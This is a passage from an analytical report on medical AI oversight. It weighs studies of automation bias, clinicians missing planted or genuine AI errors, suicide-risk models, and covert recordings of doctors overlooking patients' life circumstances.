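The study's abstract describes GPT-4's change from 0.62 to 0.59 as an increase, so either the wording or one of the figures is wrong. The other figures suggest that the error is in the 0.59. The same 200 patients without suicidal thoughts served as the comparison for both groups with plans. For the patients who reported a plan later, GPT-4 had a sensitivity of 0.74 and a precision of 0.48 when given the attempt history, which implies about 96 false alarms among the 200. With the same 96 false alarms, a precision of 0.54 for the 140 patients who had a plan at the start would mean that GPT-4 correctly flagged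 about 113 of them, or about 80%.

If that is right, adding the attempt history made GPT-4 flag many more patients of every kind. Its false alarms rose from about 58 to about 96. Only 14 of the 200 patients had ever attempted suicide, so more than 20 of the new false alarms must have involved patients whose text now ended with "I have never attempted suicide before." GPT-4's instructions listed explicit mentions of suicide as a sign of risk, and this sentence contains one. GPT-4 may have flagged these patients because of a sentence that indicated lower risk, much as the software in Ruth's clinic raised an alarm over pills she had so far survived taking.

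With the fact, the clinicians caught about eight more of the 140 patients and raised about ten fewer false alarms among the 200. Their lead over GPT-4 in precision grew from 10 points to 23 when both had the fact. It should have shrunk if their advantage had come only from knowing more.

The model was from 2023 and had simple instructions, and a current one might well understand the sentence. The history of an earlier attempt was also useful without anyone interpreting it. A rule that flagged all patients with an earlier attempt and no others would have caught only 39% of the 140, but 80% of its flags would have been right, a higher precision than the clinicians achieved with both the patient's words and the attempt history.

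### Cases that arrive complete

In the Brightside study, the researchers chose which fact to add. In many comparisons between doctors and language models, researchers supply the whole case. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes several studies from 2025, all using fixed clinical cases, in which models matched or outperformed physicians at diagnosis and treatment planning.

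Someone who writes up a case has already asked the questions, examined the patient and decided which details to include. Testing a model on the written case can show how well it reasons from those details, but not whether it would have noticed a missing one. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a 2026 study tested an AI system called MIRA on 311 cases with simulated patient records, and MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for physicians. But there is usually nothing to know about a simulated patient beyond the record, so a doctor can't know much that the system doesn't.

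Complete cases are still useful for studying re-checking, because they rule out context as an explanation. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that combined diagnoses from clinicians and AI models, all working from written vignettes. Groups with several people and several models gave the most reliable answers, which the researchers attribute to people and models making different kinds of errors. This complementarity, in which clinicians and models do better together than either does alone, occurred without anyone having met the patient.

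To learn whether a model looks for missing context, researchers would have to remove a fact that changes the right answer. In the X-ray example, they could delete the line about the cough. A good reader would ask about the cough, or at least explain that the answer depends on it, rather than diagnose pneumonia as if the case were complete. Giving doctors the same shortened case would show whether they are better at noticing the gap. A model might not ask, given the poor information gathering in the drafted replies to patients described earlier.

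### Fifty-two studies of clinicians working with AI

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarizes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams also did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one passed the case to the other. Hindustan Times, apparently describing the same analysis, reports that teams outperformed clinicians alone by an average of seven percentage points, and that fewer than half of the teams did better than either one alone.

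The value of human review is measured by comparing clinicians who use AI with the AI alone. If clinicians are right 70% of the time, the AI 85% and the two together 77%, the team is seven points better than the clinicians alone but eight points worse than the AI alone. The seven-point gain does not show that the clinicians contributed anything, because they may only have moved partway towards the AI's more accurate answers. Most teams seem to have failed to beat the AI alone or to have been no better than the clinician alone.

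The meaning of those failures depends on how many of the 52 studies gave clinicians information that the AI lacked, which neither summary reports. If both sides usually had the same scan or written case, the clinicians could only re-check the AI's work, and we would learn little from the result about context. If the clinicians often had the patient's history too and still did no better than the AI, that would be much stronger evidence against them. Averaging the two kinds of study can hide this difference. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists benefited from the history but not from the AI, so a comparison that only gave or withheld the AI would have missed the benefit of the history.

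Research in other fields has had similar results. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. In those studies, people working with AI did not, on average, outperform whichever of the two did better alone. The paper argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic because most of the studies gave people little help with learning, such as telling them the right answer after each case. A radiologist who found out each time whether the faint patch was real could learn how much a prediction of 30% should change her mind after she has looked at the image.

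## Experiments that show clinicians wrong AI output

Researchers have tested how well clinicians check a model's work by showing them output with known errors, usually ones the researchers had written themselves.

The kind of error planted in an experiment determines what a clinician needs to know to catch it. Suppose software drafts a reply to Ruth Adler's question about taking her pills at night. If the draft tells her to take her nightly tablet every morning, anyone can see the mistake from the draft itself. If it calls the pills by the name of her old drug, Dr Lund has to check her medication list. If it answers her joke with another joke, only someone who knows that her brother has just died can see the mistake. Nearly all the errors in the experiments below were ones that a clinician could find without knowing the patient.

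### How researchers measure automation bias

Automation bias means giving an automated recommendation too much weight. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can show correct output to one group of doctors and wrong output to another, for the same cases, and use the difference in accuracy as a measure of the bias.

That difference combines the harm done by wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice. Suppose doctors working alone diagnose a case correctly 75% of the time, correct advice raises this to 90%, and wrong advice lowers it to 60%. The two advised groups differ by 30 points, but only 15 of those are harm from wrong advice. The other 15 are the benefit of correct advice. Separating the two effects requires a comparison group that receives no advice.

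It can also be reasonable to accept a wrong output. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly and a model 96%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on roughly 22 of every 100 recordings, and the model will be right on about 19 of those. Unless she can tell which disagreements the model has wrong, she will be right most often if she always follows it, which means accepting all its errors. Missing an error is a sign of bias only if she had good reason to doubt the output, either from the case itself or from the model's past performance.

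A doctor who distrusts the model will catch more of its errors but also disregard more of its correct answers, as the radiologists who neglected CheXpert's predictions did. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. An experiment that shows only wrong output would make such physicians look like excellent reviewers, because it would not count the correct answers they disregard.

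### Three planted errors in six cases

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences report a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

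According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced by the trial-tracking website Syfrah (2025), physicians listed three possible diagnoses for each case with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. The best final diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable one earned nine. Each of the other items earned at most one point, so the score depended mainly on the final diagnosis.

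| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the drop in accuracy in the altered cases, because they include the three cases in which both groups had the same advice. Each group made 132 diagnoses, and the group given planted errors got about 19 fewer right. If all 19 were among the 66 diagnoses made with altered advice, accuracy on those was about 62% instead of 90%.

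NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The planted errors could mislead only physicians who opened the recommendations, so they may have lowered those physicians' accuracy by about 40 points. This estimate is rough because it assumes that anyone who used ChatGPT used it for all six cases.

The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so an unknown part of the gap comes from clinicians missing useful help rather than being misled. But wrong output can also make clinicians less accurate than they would be without it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues that measured clinicians' baseline accuracy without AI. Predictions from a systematically biased model reduced that accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations of the predictions added, accuracy was 63.9%, an improvement that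 could be due to chance.

Physicians in the Lahore trial were still quite prone to automation bias after 20 hours of training in AI. The trial can't show whether the training reduced that bias, because every participant had received it, and untrained physicians might have done worse. It therefore doesn't support the claim in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) that training made no difference. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) has since tested ways of reducing the bias.

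Because the cases were written, the physicians could catch errors only by checking the recommendation against the case or a reference book. By the estimate above, they still reached the right diagnosis in most of the altered cases. Some may have done so without noticing the error, for instance because they had decided on a diagnosis before reading the recommendation.

Clinicians seem to do much worse when they have to point out false statements themselves. Ashoo describes a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians read medical information generated by GPT-4o in simulated encounters. They detected 15.8% of the statements the model had made up, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. The clinicians as a group did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher.

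### A model that gets steadily worse

In these studies, reviewers judged one output at a time. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers notice that a whole system has stopped working. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors.

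For each recording, participants saw the patient's age group and sex, where on the chest it was made, a picture of the sound, and a recommendation from an AI system that they had been told was 96% accurate. In fact, the researchers had set the recommendations by hand. Nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, to give participants a further sign that something had broken.

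Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers expected that answering first, a technique called cognitive forcing, would help participants reject bad advice.

Across both groups, the share of correct answers fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 90% on the first ten, so review made those results worse. Participants must have overridden about one in ten of the correct recommendations if they never caught the single wrong one, and about one in five if they always caught it. On the last ten, participants rejected 58% of the wrong recommendations, whereas accepting all of them would have scored zero.

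As soon as the system began to fail, though, participants did worse with the AI than without it. The group that answered first gave an unaided answer to every recording, and these answers did not become significantly less accurate as the experiment went on. In the last three sets of recordings, they were more accurate than the answers participants gave with the AI's help. The mismatched pictures can't explain the drop in accuracy in the last set, since participants saw the same pictures when they gave their unaided answers.

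In the last ten recordings, participants who answered before seeing the recommendation ended up with 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The 12.5-point gap has a standard error of about seven points, so it could be due to chance and is not enough to conclude that cognitive forcing does harm. But there is no sign of the benefit the researchers predicted.

In that last set, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right exactly when they disagreed with it. Each time someone in the answer-first group changed an answer to match the AI, they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

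They could also see how often the system disagreed with their own answers, which the other group could not. A doctor who is right 80% of the time would disagree with the system about three of the first ten recordings and eight of the last ten. A change that large means either the system or the doctor has become much less reliable, and many participants seem to have suspected themselves. The answer-first group lost confidence in its unaided answers, although they were as good as before, and this confidence fell sooner than trust in the AI did. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes.

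Their self-doubt is understandable, because they had read that the system was 96% accurate, nobody had told them which of their answers were right, and nearly half had no professional experience. Schlicker and colleagues found the same results after adjusting for experience, but with only 11 experienced doctors they could hardly have detected any but a very large difference. A real fault might also be harder to notice than this one, because it might come and go or affect only some patients.

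The participants had no patient to question, so the experiment tested only re-checking by ear. In a clinic, a doctor who hears a doubtful murmur can also ask whether the patient gets breathless on the stairs, and may decide from the answer whether to believe the software.

### When outcomes contradict the model

Feedback after every patient did not stop most physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) from trusting a classification that had no basis. Feedback might still have helped the participants described above, as it seemed likely to help the radiologists in the X-ray experiment.

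The physicians imagined they were treating a rare, invented disease with a drug still under development. They saw 60 patients one after another. An AI system had supposedly labeled 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and then learned at once whether the patient had recovered.

The labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, which had 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, which had 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each kind of patient, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

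| | Labeled highly sensitive | Labeled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: average rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

When physicians followed the AI's labels, the results seemed to support the labels. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients labeled highly sensitive and 17 of the other 30. About 19 of the patients labeled highly sensitive would then recover, compared with 14 of the others. A physician who counted recoveries would think the AI had been right, but the difference arose because she had treated more of the patients labeled highly sensitive. To find the mistake, she had to compare only the patients she had treated, who recovered equally often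 under both labels.

Even a physician who made that comparison would not have had conclusive evidence. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance can easily produce a 14-point difference in recovery rates, and can just as easily hide a real difference of that size. A physician who initially assumed that the AI had been properly tested therefore had some reason to keep believing it. Vinas and colleagues similarly acknowledge that they had not said whether the system had been validated, that the physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and that doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The results therefore can't fully distinguish bias from sensible deference.

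The physicians' ratings in the second experiment are harder to defend. The average physician left about 25 patients untreated and could see that most of them got better, yet rated the drug as at least moderately effective. The rating of 67.6 is close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so perhaps many physicians reported that figure and forgot to subtract the recoveries that would have happened anyway. People often make this mistake without any AI. But it would affect the ratings for both labels equally, so it can't explain why the physicians rated the same useless drug 20 points higher for patients with one label than for those with the other.

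In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI unreliable followed its labels about as much as those who trusted it. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, so having a medical degree did not obviously protect physicians from the AI's influence.

The physicians in this experiment knew nothing about a patient except the label, so they could neither re-check it nor supply context. But they could have learned from earlier patients how far to trust the system. That would be even harder in a real clinic, where patients' outcomes may take months to appear and a doctor may never hear about some of them.

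### Drafted replies to patients' messages

Checking a draft is a more familiar task. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed drafted replies to 18 invented messages from patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes them:

- a typing error in the name of a medication
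- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. The doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four drafts. Yet 90% found the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use.

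Doctors could have caught the clot and the ketoacidosis by reading the patient's message, which described the symptoms. Catching the vaccination error required up-to-date medical knowledge but no facts about the patient. A doctor can usually spot a misspelled medication name in the text, but would need the medication list if the misspelling were the name of another drug. Catching these four errors did not require knowing the patients, who were invented.

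Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four doctors edited each draft but left the error in. They were working on the text, perhaps improving its tone, but not checking whether it was right. This is another reason not to treat the number of edits to a draft as a measure of review.

Biro and colleagues did not include a comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so the study measures how many errors doctors missed, but not how many they missed because of the draft. A tired doctor with a full inbox might also overlook signs of a clot when replying without a draft. But the typing error was in the draft itself, so a doctor writing her own reply would not have had to catch it.

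Two of the four errors were omissions. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, says omissions may be especially hard to notice because the reader has to recognize what is missing. The ketoacidosis draft contained reasonable advice about stomach viruses, and only five of the 20 doctors flagged it. To flag it, a doctor had to assess the child's symptoms herself, which is most of the work the draft was meant to save.

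### Discharge summaries for real patients

One weakness of planted errors is that researchers choose them. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial that counted a model's own errors in ordinary use. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a pediatric emergency department to have their discharge documents drafted by a language model or assembled from standard templates. They analyzed 117 cases, 58 of them with drafts from the model.

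Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them. The model had added 22 statements that the record did not support, and clinicians removed 18 of them. It had also spelled out 22 abbreviations wrongly, and clinicians corrected only six.

Clinicians could have found both kinds of error by comparing the draft with the notes, but they may have relied on what they remembered about the patient instead. Anyone who had just treated the child would notice a sentence about something that never happened. The reported figures don't show which errors clinicians caught from memory and which they caught by checking the notes. Clinicians might also have deleted some of the 18 statements only to shorten the document.

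The abbreviations are more puzzling. They are often ambiguous, but the person who wrote them knows what they mean, while the model has only the letters and the words around them. If the clinicians who signed the drafts had also written the notes, they had the information the model lacked but didn't use it in 16 of 22 cases. Yesil suggests that they skimmed over expansions that looked plausible.

The researchers judged none of the discrepancies in the final records to be seriously consequential, and families in both groups understood their documents equally well. The trial took place in one department and the counts were small, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere.

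Review can sometimes remove most errors. *For the record* cites a study in which review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that a wrongly transcribed word often makes its sentence nonsensical. The doctor who dictated the note also knows what she said. A fluent draft from a language model is unlikely to contain nonsense, and because the doctor didn't dictate it, she can't check it against her memory of what she said.

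### Rare errors and the reviewer's own patients

Errors were far more common in most of these experiments than a hospital would tolerate. They affected half of the recommendations in the altered set in Lahore, half of the 40 heart sounds, and four of the 18 drafted replies. If doctors miss two-thirds of the errors in drafts like those, about 150 of every 1,000 replies they send will contain one. If, hypothetically, only one draft in 100 had a serious error and doctors missed the same share, about seven of every 1,000 replies would contain one.

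They might well miss more than two-thirds, however. Biro and colleagues, quoted in Medical Economics, suggest that doctors' vigilance may have fallen because most of the drafts were fine. It would presumably fall further if only one draft in 100 were bad. But participants in a simulation know that no patient will be hurt, so some may read less carefully than at work. The experiments are therefore good evidence that clinicians often fail to re-check, but they give a poor estimate of how often this happens in practice.

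The experiments show that clinicians are bad at re-checking AI output, but they can't establish that the benefit of review comes from context, because nearly all of them involved no patients the clinicians knew. Checking the output and adding context also depend on the same few seconds of attention. A doctor who approves a draft too quickly to notice the signs of ketoacidosis in the message may also approve a cheerful reply to Ruth before he has thought of her brother.

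Researchers could plant errors in drafted replies and have doctors review the replies to their own patients, with a check to stop any faulty reply from going out. Some errors would contradict the patient's message or chart, while others would contradict only something the doctor had earlier reported knowing. A second doctor who had never met the patients would review the same drafts. If the patients' own doctors caught more of the errors that only they could recognize than the second doctor did, but no more of the errors that contradicted the message or chart, that would be evidence that they were supplying context.

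## Observation of clinicians at work

Context helps a patient only if the clinician already knows it or finds it out, and then uses it in her decision. Researchers have studied both steps by secretly recording doctors with their patients. Other researchers have asked clinicians who use risk models, or may soon have to, what they think they add to the models' predictions.

### The patient who lost his job

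Saul Weiner and Alan Schwartz of the University of Illinois at Chicago study what they call contextual errors, in which care fits a patient's disease but not their circumstances. For example, a woman's diabetes might be getting out of control because she can no longer see well enough to inject her insulin correctly, and her doctor responds by raising the dose.

For a study published in 2010, Weiner, Schwartz and their colleagues sent actors to 111 internists at 14 practices. The doctors had agreed to see some fake patients but did not know which ones they were. In the UIC podcast *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care*, Weiner describes one of the four scripts. A man with worsening asthma remarks, "Boy, it's been tough since I lost my job." If the doctor asks about this, the man's answer depends on the version of the script. In the simple version, he is on his wife's insurance,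 and the doctor should just increase his asthma medication. In another version, he can't afford his expensive medication and takes it only every other day. The doctor should then switch him to a cheaper drug or refer him to a program that helps with the cost.

Some versions also included a medical complication, in this case acid reflux, which the doctor could discover by following up a different hint.

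| What the doctor had to discover | Visits with an error-free plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% |
| A medical complication | 38% |
| A problem in the patient's life | 22% |
| Both | 9% |

Doctors asked about 51% of the hints about patients' lives and 63% of the medical hints. Failing to ask explains much of the drop in error-free plans from 73% to 22%, but probably not all of it. If half of the doctors had asked, and those who asked had done as well as doctors in the simple version, about 37% of the plans would have been free of errors. Since only 22% were, some doctors must have heard that the patient couldn't afford his medication and still prescribed more of it.

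Weiner and Schwartz use "context" only for a patient's circumstances and behavior. In this report, it also includes reflux that the patient hasn't mentioned, since a model working from his file would not have received that information. The doctors often failed to uncover both kinds of fact, but they were worse at uncovering facts about patients' lives. Longer visits did not seem to help, since UIC reports no relationship between the length of a visit and whether the doctor got these cases right.

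The researchers built an opportunity for error into every visit, so these percentages do not show how often doctors make errors in ordinary practice. The doctors were also meeting the actors for the first time. A doctor who had treated the man for years might already have known about his job, or noticed that he sounded worried.

The errors were almost invisible in the doctors' own records. Schwartz, Weiner and colleagues, in *Uncharted territory*, estimated that mistakes of all kinds in 399 of these visits would have cost about $174,000 in missed or unnecessary care. Someone who had only the medical records could have identified $8,745 of that, or 5%. If a doctor writes that the patient's asthma is worse and that she has increased his medication, the note looks like good care. A model that reads the note will find nothing wrong with it, and nor will a colleague who re-checks it. (Schwartz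 and Weiner own a company that offers this kind of undercover testing, though they report that it had not yet earned them anything.)

### Hidden recorders

Real patients do not follow a script, so researchers can't know in advance what a doctor should discover. For *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (2013), Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues asked patients at two Veterans Affairs clinics to carry hidden recorders into appointments with 139 doctors in training, all of whom had consented to the study. The researchers searched each patient's record for red flags, such as missed appointments or rising blood pressure, that might have a cause in the patient's life. Two people then listened separately to each recording and noted whether the doctor asked about the red flag, whether an explanation came out, and whether the doctor's plan took account of it.

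The doctors asked about 177 of 548 red flags (32%). Explanations emerged for 208, sometimes because the patient volunteered them, and the doctors' plans took account of 123 of those (59%). The 59% probably overstates how well the doctors did, because if a doctor didn't ask and the patient didn't volunteer anything, the researchers couldn't know there was something to take into account.

Missed appointments and missed tests made up over a third of the red flags. The doctors asked about only 14% of these, compared with 43% of the other red flags. Software can find a missed appointment in a record, but only the patient can say whether he forgot, couldn't get a lift or was afraid of the result.

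Over the next nine months, the original problem improved for 71% of patients whose plan took account of their circumstances and 46% of those whose plan did not. Nobody assigned the plans at random, so doctors may have adapted them more often for patients whose problems were easier to solve. The researchers also counted any improvement, even a slight fall in blood pressure. Of the 44 patients whose red flag was high blood pressure or an unfilled prescription, 42 improved, whichever kind of plan they had. Among the other patients, 59% improved when the plan took account of their circumstances and 33% when it did not, so those two categories don't explain the difference.

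Patients who had seen the same doctor at their previous visit also did better, whether or not the plan took account of their circumstances. This could mean that knowing a patient helps in ways the recordings didn't capture. However, the estimate is very imprecise, and patients who had seen the doctor two or three visits earlier did no better than the rest. Weiner and colleagues say they can't interpret the finding, and it is too weak to show how much Dr Lund's ten years with Ruth help in her care.

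How often clinicians ask about red flags varies a good deal between clinics. *Covert audio recording of the clinical encounter to identify learning needs* (2026) reports on 51 visits to 11 doctors training in pediatrics, who asked about only six of 50 red flags and adapted two plans. Feedback made no significant difference, though only 13 of the visits took place after it. The results were slightly better in a much larger Veterans Affairs program. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) reports that 666 clinicians received feedback on recorded visits over two years, and the share of known circumstances they took into account rose from 67% to 72%.

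### Putting the patient's circumstances on the screen

If doctors don't ask, a hospital could collect the information and show it to them. Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care*, tested this in 452 recorded visits to 39 clinicians at two academic health centers in Chicago. Before each visit, the patient answered seven questions about difficulties such as taking medication or getting equipment, usually with a research assistant's help. In 177 visits chosen at random, the clinician's note opened with a box listing the patient's answers and red flags that software had found in the record. Sometimes an alert also interrupted the clinician, for instance to warn against a plan that seemed unsuitable. In the other 275 visits, the clinician saw neither the box nor the alerts.

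| | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician asked about the red flag | 50.2% | 59.4% |
| Plan took account of the patient's circumstances | 50.1% | 57.7% |
| Red flag had improved about six months later | 48.5% | 42.6% |

The prompts made clinicians more likely to ask and to adapt their plans, but patients were no better off. The results in the bottom row look worse with the prompts, but the two groups were about the same after statistical adjustment. That adjustment is a little odd because it holds constant whether the clinician adapted the plan, which is the main way the prompts could have helped.

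The trial was also far too small to detect the expected benefit. Across both groups, the odds of improvement were about twice as high when the plan took account of the patient's circumstances (a chance of roughly 56% instead of 37%). The prompts led clinicians to adapt about eight more plans in every 100. Even if adapting the plan caused the whole difference between those chances, only one or two more patients in every 100 would have improved. The result therefore doesn't show that context is useless, because the prompts changed too few plans to help many patients.

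Weiner and colleagues also conclude that clinicians pay less attention to written information than to what patients tell them. The odds that a clinician asked about a red flag were 85% lower if the patient had marked it on the questionnaire than if the patient mentioned it aloud. But this comparison included the visits without prompts, in which clinicians could not have ignored the questionnaire because they never saw it. Clinicians were more likely to ask about a red flag when the software displayed it. An earlier trial that the paper cites, *Alerting doctors about patient life challenges*, supports the conclusion better. In that trial, veterans filled in a similar questionnaire and themselves presented the results to their doctors.

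### What clinicians say they add

None of these visits involved a model's prediction, so they can't show what a clinician does when she already has a score or a draft. Interviews come closer to that situation, but they record what clinicians believe about their own work.

Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, interviewed 30 clinicians and ten administrators at three American health systems. Two were trying out a model that estimates the risk of a suicide attempt in the 90 days after a visit. At HealthPartners, based mainly in Minnesota, case managers received a weekly list of the people with the highest scores and phoned them. At a Kaiser Permanente clinic in Washington State, a flag appeared next to high-risk patients in the clinician's schedule. The third system had not yet adopted the model.

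Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice*, held ten focus groups with 40 clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital. The clinicians were not using a model in their work, but they tried a prototype that displayed a made-up patient's risk score and the main factors behind it.

For *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* (2026), Barry, Purdue and colleagues spent 25 hours in an intensive care unit for patients recovering from heart and chest surgery and interviewed 14 nurses, doctors and other staff there. The unit had software for predicting sepsis, but staff rarely used it, so many of the examples come from ordinary bedside monitors.

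The clinicians in these studies described several kinds of contribution:

| What clinicians described | Kind of contribution |
|---|---|
| The model seems to flag some patients because their medication changed, but for them the change is a good sign | Context: the record shows the change but not what it means for the patient |
| A heart monitor signals a dangerous rhythm because the patient is brushing his teeth | Context: someone has to look at the patient |
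| A busy nurse is behind with her charting, so the software has old data | Context, until she catches up |
| A patient with many past hospital stays or suicide attempts has no flag | Re-checking, if the model received those facts |
| Sepsis software confuses sepsis with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood | Mostly re-checking: the clinician interprets similar data better |
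| A flagged patient already has all the help available | Deciding what to do about the risk |
| A clinician fears a lawsuit if she does nothing about a flag | Legal responsibility |

The medication example is the closest to Ruth's case. The HealthPartners case manager who gave it noticed that the model seemed to pick out people who had changed medication or started seeing additional clinicians, which she saw as progress for them. Dr Lund also changed Ruth's medication, but that change is a reason to worry more about her. The two changes could look identical in the data, but a person who knows the reason for each can tell them apart. However, nobody checked whether the case manager was right about her patients, and starting a new drug can be a dangerous time even when the change is progress.

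The toothbrush is a clearer case, because anyone who walks into the room can see that the alarm is false, even without knowing the patient well. That information is out of date a minute later. Nurses on the unit often check such alarms before they call a doctor. The delay in charting comes more from the equipment than from any limit on what software can receive. Some of the unit's devices already send their readings straight to the record, and staff were delighted with them.

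Clinicians can't always tell whether they are correcting how a model weighed its data or supplying data it lacked. In Washington, some were puzzled that patients with a history of suicide attempts had no flag. The model may not have received the history, or it may have given more weight to something else. The clinicians couldn't find out which, because they couldn't see what had gone into a score. Clinicians in all ten of Bentley and colleagues' groups wanted to see the factors behind a patient's score.

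Cardiogenic shock is common among heart surgery patients and can look much like sepsis. Staff told Barry and colleagues that their unit used the same sepsis software as the rest of the hospital, and that it probably did badly there because their patients were unusual. If so, a model trained on heart surgery patients might learn to tell the two conditions apart. The staff were relying on medical knowledge that applies to all heart surgery patients, although a nurse who examines a patient may also see signs that are not in the record.

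### Responsibility and repeated calls

Much of what clinicians talked about had little to do with the score's accuracy. The HealthPartners case managers complained of having to call the same patients again and again. Some of these patients were already in the hospital or receiving every available service, and their risk had not changed since the last call. Their managers eventually let the case managers use their discretion. A case manager who skips such a call may agree that the patient is at high risk, so a record of her decision could easily be mistaken for a rejection of the model's estimate.

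Legal liability was the most common worry in the focus groups. Many of the clinicians worried that they would be held responsible if they chose not to hospitalize a patient with a high score who then attempted suicide. Liability came up 39 times, in all ten groups, while the suggestion that clinicians should combine the model with their own judgment came up 11 times, in five groups. These counts don't measure how much each topic mattered to the participants, and the researchers had asked about barriers.

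Fear of this kind can keep clinicians from using what they know. If Dr Lund rang Ruth and became confident that she was safe, he might still send a crisis team, because that decision would be easier to defend if he turned out to be wrong. The clinic would then have a reviewer whose knowledge of the context did not affect the decision.

### How far to trust these accounts

Clinicians may overestimate their contribution. The intensive care staff said that the sepsis software did no better than their own judgment, but Barry and colleagues did not compare the two. In eight of the ten focus groups, someone said that standard suicide questionnaires were unhelpful or that an ordinary clinical interview was best. Yet Nock and colleagues, in the study described earlier, found that clinicians' assessments at the same hospital added almost nothing to what patients had reported on a tablet.

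Relying on memory also favors the clinician, because she can recall discovering that a patient couldn't pay for his medication but not the patients whose money troubles she never heard about. Interviews may also leave out whole areas of patients' lives. In *On paper it was a surgical success* (2026), a study of specialists' experiences with patients' circumstances, participants mentioned only five of the 12 kinds of circumstance in Weiner's model.

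In seven of the focus groups, clinicians called suicide risk hard or frustrating to assess, and in seven they hoped that a model would find patients they might otherwise miss, so they were not simply defending their own skill. Their examples are useful even if nobody knows how common they are. One patient brushing his teeth is enough to show that a monitor can lack a fact that a nurse has, though recordings or outcomes are needed to establish how often nurses act on such facts.

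### Having a fact and using it

Doctors seem to make more use of facts they have asked for than of facts patients volunteer. In the Chicago trial, the odds that a plan took account of a patient's circumstances were about 62 times as high if the clinician had asked about them, and about nine times as high if the patient had brought them up unprompted. Both estimates are imprecise. Much of the difference must also arise because a doctor who asks whether a patient can afford his medication is already thinking of changing it, so requiring every doctor to ask would not have as large an effect.

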